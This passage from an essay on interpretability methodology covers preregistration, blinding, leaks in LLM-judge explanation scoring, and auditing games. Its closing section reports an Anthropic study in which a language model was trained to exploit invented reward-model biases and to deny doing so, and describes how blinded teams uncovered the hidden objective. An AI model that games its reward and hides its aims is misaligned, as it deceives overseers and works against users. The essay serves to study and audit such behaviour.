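effective number of prompts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number from each template, and ρ measures how similar results from the same template are, from 0 (no more similar than results from different templates) to 1 (identical). With 200 prompts from four templates and a ρ of 0.5, the effective number is 200 / (1 + 49 × 0.5), or about 8.

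Researchers ran into this problem when they looked for signs that a language model recognises when someone is testing it. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes a probe that seemed to distinguish test questions from ordinary requests. When the researchers rewrote ordinary requests in a benchmark format such as multiple choice, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to format. They then retrained it on paired prompts that separated format from purpose, and the error fell to 7.2%.

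The choice of held-out data set can matter more than the choice of method. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested several kinds of probe on 29 data sets. When the pooled data were divided at random, accuracy varied by only about 0.01 from one part to another. When the probes were trained on 28 data sets and tested on the remaining one, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 and depended mainly on which data set was left out. A researcher who chooses the held-out data set after seeing the scores could therefore make almost any probe look good or bad.

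Random splitting can also go wrong when examples come in pairs. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of near-identical examples with opposite labels. A random split often put one example in the training set and its match in the test set, which led the probe to predict the wrong label. Its accuracy was 24%, well below chance, compared with 56% at the same layer when each pair stayed in the same set. The error was easy to notice because the score was so low. If the paired examples had shared a label, the leak would have raised the score, and a researcher hoping for a good result would have had less reason to investigate.

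*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that the language model GPT-2 small uses different circuits for the same grammatical task when the sentence template changes. Since the number of possible templates is unlimited, the researchers doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task.

Other results are more encouraging. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit that matches verbs to singular or plural subjects. Intervening on the circuit alone moved the model's preference 83% of the way to the target, compared with 82% for 13 new subjects and 85% for 36 new verb pairs. The circuit also worked in natural sentences, but failed when an extra adverb appeared in one position. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording an instruction changed the circuit about as much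 as drawing a new sample of examples did, while renaming the labels in the prompt changed it more. Some circuits do hold up outside the original template, but researchers have to test them there to find out which ones.

### Keeping the test out of reach

Held-out data lose their value if researchers keep adjusting a method until it passes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that guards against this. It compares methods for finding circuits and for finding where a network represents a particular concept. Researchers get one set of examples for discovery, another for tuning and a third for public testing. They can then upload their circuits, which a program scores on a private test set.

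One of the tasks uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The private set contains names and objects that do not appear in the public sets, so it tests whether a circuit works beyond familiar names. It is a weaker test of whether the circuit would work on sentences written by someone with a different idea of the task, because the same team generated the public and private sets. A team that can submit many versions and see each score can also gradually tune its method to the private examples without reading them.

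Mueller and colleagues also fixed several choices that researchers would otherwise make themselves, including the altered prompts used for interventions and the way of measuring success. They score each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and combine the scores so that nobody can report only the size at which their method does best. In their comparison, features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons for locating concepts, a result that people who build sparse autoencoders would not have wanted.

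A researcher can also hold out whole networks. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, 2026) proposes a three-stage procedure for this called Predict-Intervene-Validate. The researcher first derives a prediction from the supposed mechanism, registers it before generating any test data, and checks it on networks that were not used to form the idea. She then alters the mechanism directly, with suitable controls, to see whether this disrupts the network's behaviour. Finally, she freezes every setting and tests whether the claim still holds under unfamiliar conditions.

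Bugaud tried this on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. The mechanism involved parts of the network's internal state that stay the same whatever the input. On 300 new networks, the blind predictions scored 0.97, where guessing would score 0.5. At the preregistered threshold, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they identified 92% of the true cases. All 393 interventions on the mechanism had the predicted effect, as did all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. Thirteen of the 15 candidate hypotheses missed their preregistered thresholds.

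These results are strong, partly because readers can see how many hypotheses failed. But the procedure applies to claims about a population of networks, and a researcher can train hundreds of small ones. No one will train 300 copies of a large language model to check one legal feature, so a researcher testing that kind of claim usually has only new prompts and perhaps a few related models.

### Comparing a network with one that has learned nothing

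An explanation can pass a test on held-out data even if the network has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights. Several patterns in its activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive. A probe trained on some of the sentences also predicted the sentiment of others better than chance. One likely reason is that even a random network turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can find traces of words like "awful" in those numbers.

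To catch such results, Méloux and colleagues apply the same method to many random networks and see how often they do as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

B is the number of random networks, and k is the number that score at least as high as the trained network. A small p means that random networks rarely score that high.

With 1,000 review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 20 random versions of the model. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions. In another model, Pythia-160m, the team looked for the geographical location of place names. For the comparison, they kept the trained numbers that represent each word at the input and randomised only the later layers. The trained model's final layers still did significantly better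 than the randomised ones, so the test does not reject everything.

The sentiment result is weak evidence that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. If just one random network matches the trained one, p rises to 0.095 and the finding is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 level. The trained model's advantage also grew in the later layers. More random networks would give a clearer answer.

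The comparison catches explanations that come entirely from the words in the prompts, the network's architecture or the method of analysis, and not from training, but it can't catch a wrong name for something the network has learned. A feature for formality would probably beat its random counterparts easily, even if the researcher called it a legal feature. Méloux and colleagues describe the test as a very low bar.

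### One task, thousands of defensible analyses

Preregistration commits a researcher to one plan, but an equally competent colleague might register a different plan and reach a different conclusion. Ajay Pravin Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026) measured how often this happens when researchers study how GPT-2 small completes sentences about people like Mary and John. To find a circuit among the model's 32,491 connections, a researcher must choose such things as how to rank the connections, what to substitute for a removed component, and how to measure the damage. Mahale varied seven of these choices, using only options from published software, and registered the plan before the main run. Mahale also drafted two abstracts in advance, so that neither outcome could be presented as a surprise.

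A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network it mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is. The flip rate is the probability that two different combinations of choices lead to different statements:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of combinations, n is the number that lead to a given statement, and the sum covers all the statements. If six of ten combinations point to early layers and four to late layers, the flip rate is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 0.53.

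Mahale found a flip rate of 0.73, well above the limit of 0.20 set in advance. With the nine statements that occurred, the rate could have been at most 0.89. The most common statement, which came from 41% of the combinations, described a large circuit in the early layers. The second most common, from 28%, described a small circuit in the late layers.

That figure leaves out more than half of the planned analyses. Mahale had registered 18,480 combinations, but a software fault crashed every run that used one of the methods for ranking connections, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the registered standard for reproducing the model's behaviour, so there was no statement to compare. The flip rate comes from the remaining 7,561. One metric lost 13 of its 3,960 combinations and another lost 3,083, so a single metric supplied 52% of the results instead of 25%. Mahale had fixed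 the exclusion rules and disclosed the imbalance beforehand, so nobody could have chosen the exclusions to suit the result, but the 0.73 still gives too much weight to one metric.

Circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections and the statement included size. Among discovered circuits of the same size, the flip rate falls to 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of matching size, so the software does find something real. Before this adjustment, the random circuits had looked more stable than the discovered ones, at 0.68 against 0.73. That comparison was misleading because a large random circuit touches every component and always leads to the same statement. Mahale reported the registered comparison alongside the one at equal sizes. Preregistration had kept the original comparison in the paper without ensuring that it was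 a good one.

The differences went beyond the wording of the statements. Two circuits either both solved or both failed a given example about 60% of the time, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right. The flip rate was still 0.59 after standardising the most influential choice, the metric for evaluating circuits.

A researcher who sees the circuits before choosing among these options has many ways to reach the conclusion she wants. Blinding would stop her from using them. But two blinded researchers could still choose different options in good faith and disagree, and the remedy is to run many defensible analyses and report how much the answers vary. It is uncertain how much they vary for other tasks and models, since Mahale studied one task in one small, old model and had registered but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160m.

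### Registering a test that costs pennies

Medical researchers can register a trial before any patient has been treated, so they cannot already know the result. An interpretability researcher with a copy of the model can run the experiment first and register it the next day. Michelle Vaccaro discusses a similar problem in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, where each new trial takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

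Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to register how many prompts and models they tried during development, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Readers still have to trust the researchers' account. A registration can also fix the number of tests, so that nobody stops as soon as the results look good. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes how to use a pilot study to predict the number of tests needed to support a claim about a network's mechanism. Researchers can then register that number along with the claim.

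Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they analyse existing data. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* recommends that an independent data guardian give researchers a scrambled version of the data. They can test their methods on it without seeing the real relationships, and then register their plan. This works only if the guardian controls something the researchers can't get elsewhere. With a public model, that would have to be the test prompts, because anyone who has the prompts can recompute the activations.

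The evidence on whether preregistration improves results is mixed. Vaccaro cites studies in which preregistered work reported smaller effects and more null results. But *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related ones and found that the preregistered studies had no fewer positive results, no smaller effects and no fewer statistical errors. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that preregistration has no effect, but it does make it hard to treat registration as a guarantee of better results.

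### Preregistration against blinding in psychology

Psychologists have compared preregistration with blinding in an experiment. *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (Alexandra Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) describes how 120 teams analysed the same data, which covered 10,535 people in 24 countries according to Bayesian Spectacles' *A Many-Analysts Approach to the Relation Between Religiosity and Well-being*. The teams had to say whether religious people report greater well-being, and whether this depends on how normal and desirable religion is in their country.

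Sixty-one teams preregistered an analysis without seeing the data, and the other 59 developed theirs on a disguised version. All of them submitted their plans before they received the real data. For analyses of this type, Bayesian Spectacles recommends that a data manager shuffle the outcome, which here would mean giving each person's well-being score to someone else. Analysts can then see odd values and how the other variables relate to one another, but any link they find between religion and well-being is due to chance.

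The teams that preregistered had an estimated 38% probability of departing from their plan, compared with 20% for the blinded teams. Of the 11 teams that changed their rules for excluding participants, 10 had preregistered. The Bayes factor was 71, meaning the results were 71 times as probable if blinding reduced departures as if it did not. Sarafoglou and colleagues had also expected blinding to save time, but found strong evidence (a Bayes factor of 13) that both methods took about equally long.

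The blinded teams departed less from their plans because they could spot problems in the data before committing themselves. This does not show that their answers were more accurate, since nobody knew the true answers. On the first question, almost every team found a positive relationship, which left little room for the teams' hopes to affect the result. Both groups also committed to a plan in advance, so the experiment compares two ways of writing a plan and does not show how either would compare with an ordinary open analysis.

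Researchers can combine preregistration with blinding. In *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, a psychologist working on blinded data found that the registered plan contradicted itself, and could correct it without knowing which correction would favour the hypothesis. After unblinding, the team found a typing error in the code for two other hypotheses, so they already knew the results when they fixed it, although they considered the repair unambiguous.

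In *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025) describe repeating other psychologists' experiments without blinding, under preregistered plans that the original researchers had a chance to review. Disputes about data quality and coding errors still arose once everyone knew whether the original findings had held up. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen recommend showing the original researchers disguised data first, so that they can raise objections before they have a result to defend.

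Interpretability researchers could reasonably conclude from this experiment that developing a plan on disguised results helps and need not take longer than ordinary preregistration. The experiment cannot show that blinding would make their findings more accurate or be as easy to arrange. Each psychology team received a finished data set from someone else, with an outcome that a data manager could shuffle, whereas interpretability researchers often write their own prompts and can rerun the model whenever they like. The psychologists' final analyses were also mostly statistical calculations, which a plan can specify completely. Deciding from twenty passages whether a feature is about law requires judgment that can't be fully specified in advance, and using new passages doesn't stop a rater from knowing the expected answer.

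## Can explanations of features be judged by someone who does not know the expected answer?

Several research teams have had people rate features without knowing where the features came from. Hiding the label is easier than keeping raters blind, because both people and the language models that now do much of the rating can often work out what they are looking at from the material itself.

"Towards Monosemanticity", the 2023 Anthropic paper that described the Arabic script feature, reports a test in which one member of the team rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. He formed an interpretation of each one and scored it out of 14, based on his confidence in it, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the active words and the words that the feature or neuron led the model to predict. The samples came from the whole range of activity, not just the strongest examples,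 the kind that had made the BERT neuron seem to be about song titles. Over 412 samples from 162 features and neurons, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, because he could not form any hypothesis about the typical neuron.

This rater had a stake in the result and could have recognised a neuron by its mix of unrelated passages, whatever its label. A gap of 12 points is hard to attribute to generous scoring alone, but the same procedure would offer little protection against bias if two methods differed by only a point or two.

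### Judging whether an intervention worked

Raters can also judge what happens when researchers suppress a feature. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, suppressed features in FLUX.1, a network that turns noise into a picture over several steps, guided by a written prompt. They split its internal activity into features and traced which earlier features contribute to a later one. The resulting graph predicts how the picture should change if someone suppresses or strengthens a feature. For example, suppressing the features for "cat" should remove the cat, and someone then has to look at the picture to decide whether it has gone.

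The team used blinded outcome assessment in ten experiments, with 4,099 items in total. Each item paired a picture from the unaltered network with one made from the same prompt and starting noise after an intervention. The annotator saw the prompt and both pictures, then answered one question by choosing from a list of labels fixed in advance. The pairs were shuffled, and the annotator did not know which intervention had produced the second picture.

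In five of the experiments, which supplied 1,524 items, three people labelled every pair. Mazur and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two people always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. The pairs of annotators scored 0.71 to 0.80. If chance alone would give 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.76 means agreement on 88% of items. A single annotator labelled the other 2,575 items, and the only check on those labels came from a language model that can also read images.

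Annotators could still infer something about the hidden condition. FLUX.1 tends to draw a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one, so the team suppressed a feature for red along with three companion features, and compared four methods of choosing the companions. One method wrecked the object in 75.8% of pictures, and another in 0.4%. After a few hundred pairs, an annotator could probably recognise the destructive method on sight, much as patients in blinded trials recognise that they have been given MDMA. The fixed labels limit the resulting bias, because the annotator has to report the object's colour and whether it is still intact, not how well the method worked.

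In one control, the cat disappeared from 72.2% of 36 pictures when the team suppressed the cat features during the first two of the four steps, but never when they suppressed them during the last two. In another control, on reflections in water, they suppressed two features that the graph ranked as unimportant, and the annotator judged all 85 pictures unchanged. These pictures served as blanks, and the result suggests, with 95% confidence, that the annotator imagined a change in fewer than about 3.5% of such cases, although two pictures that look the same are easy to judge.

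Some of the blind labels went against the researchers' hopes. Strengthening features for emptiness was meant to help the network obey the prompt "a room without a cat", but the cat was absent from only 12.5% of pictures, compared with 8.75% without the intervention. In the colour experiment, companion features chosen from the graph gave the requested colour in 82.1% of pictures, compared with 76.7% for companions that tended to be active at the same time as the red feature. The difference was not statistically significant. The graph's companions had a clearer advantage in wrecking fewer objects, 13.8% against 21.7%, but those figures rest on one annotator. When the language model labelled the same pictures, the gap shrank to 2.5 percentage points and was no longer significant.

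The annotators and the language model also disagreed about what counts as a bat, which blinding cannot settle. In one experiment, the team suppressed features linked to baseball but left alone those that respond to the word "bat". Both the annotators and the model labelled the resulting pictures without knowing the condition. The annotators judged that 87.5% of the pictures showed a bat-shaped object that was no longer recognisable as a baseball bat. The model's figure was 37.5%, because it labelled many of the same plain sticks as clear bats.

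Blinding covered only the labels. Mazur and colleagues had already inspected roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs to find promising cases, so the success rates do not apply to a typical feature. They did choose the cases before knowing whether the interventions would succeed, which avoids the worst kind of selection bias.

### When the pictures reveal the method

Removing the labels is less effective at blinding judges when each method has a recognisable style. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of producing pictures that show what a feature in a vision network responds to. MACO adjusts an image until the feature is strongly active. DiffExplainer searches for a written prompt that makes an image generator produce suitable pictures. EnergyDPS, the paper's own method, uses the feature's activity to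 steer an image generator directly.

Four people and two language models rated pictures meant to explain 100 randomly chosen features. For each feature and method, they saw four pictures without the method's name, described what the pictures had in common, and scored how clear this was from 1 to 4. The people's average score was 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. Both language models also scored EnergyDPS highest, at 2.90 and 3.09, and the raters' descriptions of its pictures varied least.

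But MACO's pictures often contain fine, unnatural patterns, while EnergyDPS's look like photographs. After the first few sets, a rater could tell them apart without a label. The team could have asked raters to guess which method made each set, as medical researchers do to calculate a blinding index.

A more serious problem is that pictures can score well even when raters misidentify what the feature responds to. Zhou and colleagues tuned the methods to produce pictures that activated the features about equally strongly, which makes the comparison fairer. But if four pictures show dogs on grass and the feature responds to grass, raters will agree confidently on "dogs". The researchers warn that relying on natural-looking images may bias explanations towards what looks plausible. Blanks would help, in this case four pictures from the same generator with no feature steering it. If raters gave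 these high scores, the scores would mostly reflect how natural the pictures looked.

Text is easier to disguise. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models rated 75 features, 25 from each of three autoencoders. Each feature appeared as 15 short passages under an anonymous number, in the same layout, and the researchers matched the three groups for how often their features were active. The models could also answer that a feature had no clear concept. The two models' average scores for each feature had a correlation of 0.74. The format gave them little to identify an autoencoder by. But it showed only the passages on which each feature was most active, and Anthropic's team had avoided doing this because it can hide a feature's other meanings.

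### Asking a question that has a right answer

A blinded rater who is asked for an opinion can still only judge whether an explanation looks convincing. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of explanations for 40 features without seeing the automatic scores or each other's ratings. One researcher agreed with the automatic verdict on whether the explanation was good enough for 38 of the 40 features, and the other agreed for 37. This is close agreement about plausibility, but an incorrect explanation can also look plausible, such as "legal language" for a feature that responds to formality.

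*SAEExplainer* (2026) set a more demanding task, in which people read an explanation and then chose which of two passages activated the feature. The passages were similar in meaning, which made it harder to succeed with a vague explanation. The researchers hid the name of the method that had written the explanation, the feature's number and the correct answer. With explanations from the team's own method, people averaged 43.67 correct answers out of 50, more than with any competing method. Guessing would average 25. A rater who hopes for a particular result can do little to influence a test like this, because the network's activity determines the correct answer.

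### How one model scores another's explanation

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to test by hand. Researchers therefore have one language model write the explanations and another test them. For the legal feature, the first model receives passages marked with the feature's activity on each token and might write "formal wording in contracts". The second model receives this explanation and a new set of passages, but not the feature's activity on them. It then does one of three tasks.

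In simulation, it predicts how active the feature is on every token. The score is the correlation between its predictions and the true activity:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here a is the true activity on a token, p is the predicted activity, ā and p̄ are their averages, and the sums cover every token in every passage. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the true activity score about 0.

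In detection, a model only has to identify which passages activate the feature. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes software for these tests, considers this easier than simulation, so smaller and cheaper models can do it reliably. Fuzzing is closer to simulation. The software marks certain tokens in each passage, and the model judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The marks show where the feature was active if the passage activated it, and are decoys otherwise.

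The usual score for yes-or-no answers is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active passages answered "yes" + share of inactive passages answered "no")

Suppose a test contains 20 active passages and 5 inactive ones. A model that always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5, the same as guessing.

People and models often give the same answers on such tests. For *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the explaining and judging for 30 features, and their predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time. This agreement is a reasonable argument for replacing people with a cheaper judge, but it is not evidence that the test is sound, because if the passages contain a clue to the answer, both kinds of judge can use it.

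As with probes, a network that has learned nothing can score well. In Anthropic's 2023 simulation test, features from a network with shuffled weights had a higher median score than those from the trained network. Many of the shuffled network's features were active on just one token, which made them easy to describe and predict. The blinded human raters scored the trained network higher, partly because their scoring also covered what each feature made the model predict next.

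### Scoring well without the explanation

The language model that judges an explanation does not know which passages are active, so it is blinded to the assignment. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how well a simple rule could do on the same tests while ignoring both the explanation and the text. Chen took 1,001 fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features. The tests covered 500 randomly chosen features of the language model GPT-2 small.

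The clue comes from how the software prepares the passages. To make an active passage, it takes the token on which the feature is most active and the eight tokens on either side. The most active token was therefore in the middle of a 17-token passage in 91.3% of cases. The software then marks every token with at least 30% of the maximum activity, which almost always includes the middle one.

An inactive passage has no active tokens to mark, so the software picks positions at random. But it resets its random number generator every time, so it picks the same positions in each inactive passage of a test. These positions almost never include the middle. The software also marks too many tokens, because it sets the number by counting all the tokens with any activity in the active passages, not just those above the 30% threshold. Inactive passages average 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 in active ones.

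Two rules that ignore the explanations score higher than the language models given the tests, which averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token carries a mark scores 0.979, and a rule that uses only the number of marks scores 0.969.

Neuronpedia kept the passages, the activity and the models' answers, but not the marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks used for these figures from the scoring software's code, after inferring which version the site had used. A mistake in the reconstruction would change only the positions of the marks in inactive passages. With those positions drawn at random instead, the middle-token rule scores 0.880 and beats the language models on 523 of the 1,001 tests, which could easily be chance. The counting rule's score of 0.969 is more reliable because it does not depend on the positions.

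Nobody had told the judges in these tests the answer, so they were blind in the ordinary sense. But they could still get the answer from how the test was built, as Clever Hans did from the tilt of a questioner's head. Test builders have to know which passages activate the feature, and any difference in how they treat active and inactive passages can leave a trace. Checking that the label is hidden will not reveal such a trace, so someone has to try to answer the test without the explanation.

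Changing the software can leave the clue in a different place. EleutherAI's current program no longer centres passages by default, but it marks the same position in every inactive passage, and only 4.3% of active passages have a mark there. A rule that classifies a passage as inactive whenever that position is marked scores 0.978. Chen also noticed that the program had shown 10 of each feature's 50 test passages to the model that wrote the explanation, so those passages were not held out.

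Simulation tests can also leak information about the answer through the order of the passages. In a set published by OpenAI, the five passages that most activate each neuron come first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five passages and none in the rest has an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activity, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. Chen chose this rule after looking at the data. GPT-4 had not seen the passages in this order, so the result shows only how much information the order contains.

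### How much the marks can reveal

There is an exact limit on how well a judge can do from the marks alone:

best possible balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + D)

D measures how differently the software marks active and inactive passages. It is the largest difference, over all groups of mark patterns, between a group's probability in active passages and its probability in inactive ones. Suppose 70% of active passages have two marks and 30% have four, while 20% of inactive passages have two and 80% have four. Then D is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, and the limit is 0.75. The rule "yes if there are two marks" reaches this limit because it is right for 70% of active passages and 80% of inactive ones, and ½ × (0.7 + 0.8) = 0.75.

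If the software marks active and inactive passages in the same way, D is 0 and no rule based on marks can do better than guessing. Chen worked out that giving each inactive passage the marks of a randomly chosen active passage for the same feature would remove the clue, but did not build such a test. Detection avoids the problem more simply by showing the passages unmarked.

### Giving the judge the wrong explanation

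Even if a test contains a clue, the judge may not use it. Researchers can check whether it does by shuffling the explanations, so that the judge receives one written for a different feature. Its score should then fall to about zero if it relies on the explanation, but will stay the same if it relies on the layout.

Chen ran this control on ordinary web text, after removing the clue that position had given. The new test used about ten 64-token passages for each of 49 features. In half of them the feature was active at a random position, and the other half were random passages. The main judge was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between set answers instead of writing text. Its predictions correlated with the true activity at 0.331 on average when it had the right explanation, and at 0.013 when it had the wrong one. The best rule that predicted activity at one fixed position for all features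 scored 0.015.

Jev therefore used the explanations. About 0.285 of its 0.331 score came from picking out the right tokens within a passage rather than recognising which passages were active. A smaller open model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.194 with the right explanation and 0.019 with the wrong one. But 0.194 was about the same as the 0.171 scored by a rule that used the true activity to choose the best position for each feature. Passing the shuffled-explanation control shows that a judge uses the explanation, but measuring how much the explanation improves its score also requires a comparison with simple rules.

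Training a judge on passages that contain the clue is riskier. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages and tested it on 100 new features, where it scored 0.526. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438. On the web text, the version trained with explanations scored only 0.193. Testing it only on more Neuronpedia passages would have made it look far better at using explanations than it was.

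### Does the clue change which features look best?

Researchers often use these scores to rank features or compare autoencoders, so a clue that raised every score equally would do limited harm. Chen preregistered a test of whether the clue changes the ranking. If the clue seriously distorted the ranking, Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's passages should depend more on how concentrated each feature's activity was in the middle than on how well its explanation worked on natural text. The rank correlation was 0.51 with concentration and 0.73 with the scores on natural text. The test therefore did not show that the clue changed the ranking.

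Using Neuronpedia's passages may have raised the scores. Jev scored an average of 0.478 on those passages and 0.331 on the natural text, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower on the natural text. But the natural-text passages were also longer, and more of them were ones where the feature was inactive, which could account for part of the drop.

The language models on Neuronpedia also showed little sign of following the middle mark. In the first 50 features on the site, each of three models judged 16 passages where that mark pointed to the wrong answer and got 14 or 15 right, though 16 passages are too few to be conclusive. The models may have used the number of marks, since they tended to do better on features where counting the marks worked well.

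The ranking test could have missed a moderate effect. When Chen tried it on invented scores that mixed the clue with the truth, it always detected harm if the clue had a weight of at least 0.7, but not always at lower weights. The test used one judge and features from one autoencoder.

Rankings can also change when nothing hints at the expected answer. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of score, including simulation, detection and fuzzing, on features from two language models. They varied the source of the text, the random draw of passages, the model that wrote the explanations and the wording of the explanations. For simulation in the smaller model, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the explanation's wording changed.

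Much of this instability was not visible in the average scores. For three of the four kinds of score, including simulation and detection, the ten best features on one draw of passages were no more likely than randomly chosen features to be among the ten best on another. The order of Chen's 49 features changed much less between two sets of passages, so the problem may depend on the judge and the features. A researcher who wants to study the ten best-explained features should score them again on a fresh draw before concluding that they are the best.

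## What have tests with properties planted in models shown?

A fresh sample of passages can show whether an explanation's score is stable, but not whether the explanation is true, because nobody knows for certain what a natural feature represents. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known property in a model. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden property, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. This is interpretability's closest equivalent to the fake signals secretly added to LIGO's data.

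The comparison with LIGO is limited because researchers have to train a language model further to plant a property in it. This training changes the model the auditors are studying, possibly in unintended ways, whereas LIGO's injectors left the detectors unchanged.

### One hidden objective, four teams

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game played at Anthropic. The organisers started with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. Developers often train such models using a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a human judge. The organisers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Haiku on made-up articles about these mistakes, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and not to admit this when asked. The intended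 hidden objective was to do whatever reward models supposedly favour, even when users would not want it.

Before the game, the organisers checked that they had planted a general objective and not just 47 separate habits. They first tested the five mistakes they had left out of the second stage of training, and the model had begun to exploit those too. They then put a news article about a new mistake into the prompt and asked a question about something else. The model often acted on the new mistake in its answer. It did so less when the article attributed a similar preference to other groups, such as mathematicians, so the model had not just become more suggestible. The organisers also confirmed that the model could list all 52 mistakes when asked directly about the fictional Oxford study that had catalogued them, so a team could win by asking the right question.

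Four teams then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and identify more than 90% of the 52 mistakes.

| Team | Access | Route to the made-up articles | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | One revealing feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Same as Team 1 | Odd replies, then related features | 31 |
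| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Clues in the model's replies, then keyword searches | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find them | More than 70 |

The first three teams won by finding the fabricated articles, which were one in 10,000 of the texts in the main training dataset they were given. After that, completing the list was easy. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the mistakes. Team 3 never used the network's internals, so access to the training data was at least as important as access to the internals. Team 4's researchers also came from outside Anthropic, so we cannot tell from the game how much of the difference was due to access.

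The organisers had planned only one team with sparse autoencoders. On the first morning, one member found the articles in 90 minutes, before most of the team's Californian members were awake. The organisers put that person and anyone who had seen the solution in Team 1, and everyone else in Team 2. This was a sensible way to keep Team 2 blind, and its success counts as a separate one. But Team 1 exists only because one person was quick, so its 90 minutes is the best time from a larger group and a poor guide to how long the method usually takes.

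Accidents also helped two of the teams. The organisers had forgotten to remove telltale labels from 44 of about 70,000 training examples, and Team 2 used them. Team 3 reached the articles by searching for Carlos Mendoza, a fictional name that often appeared in text written by language models. Marks and colleagues think both teams would have succeeded anyway, and Team 3 was about to search for "reward model". The game also had no harmless model as a control, so it could not show how often the same teams would have accused one.

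### What the sparse autoencoders contributed

Team 1's researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the most active features. After almost 200, the researcher found one that was also active on the made-up articles. The key phrase in the sentence came from the game's instructions, which had asked the teams to look for concerning behaviours.

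Marks and colleagues at first thought the autoencoder had uncovered information the model had learned but would not output. They then entered the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks texts by similarity in meaning and did not use the audited model. One of the made-up articles ranked 20th. Team 1's autoencoder may therefore have worked as an elaborate way to find documents about badly behaved AI.

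In a follow-up study of eight techniques, the autoencoders did better than the search in some cases. They could lead an auditor from a recipe with unwanted chocolate to the articles about reward models, although the recipe never mentioned AI. They also worked on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. Only 83 features were active on more than 90% of these markers, few enough for an auditor to read through easily, and two of them concerned reward-model mistakes.

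This follow-up is weaker evidence than the game because the researchers already knew the answer. They thought of examining the marker only after noticing that one of the revealing features was often active there. Another technique, strengthening or weakening features to see which ones caused a behaviour, worked best with settings they describe as non-obvious. A blind auditor would have had to choose the prompt and settings without knowing which ones led to the articles. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes had to guess what a blind auditor would have tried, and they call for more blinded experiments. The game shows that blind researchers can find a planted objective with sparse autoencoders, but most of the evidence that autoencoders add something an easier search would miss comes from people who were no longer blind.

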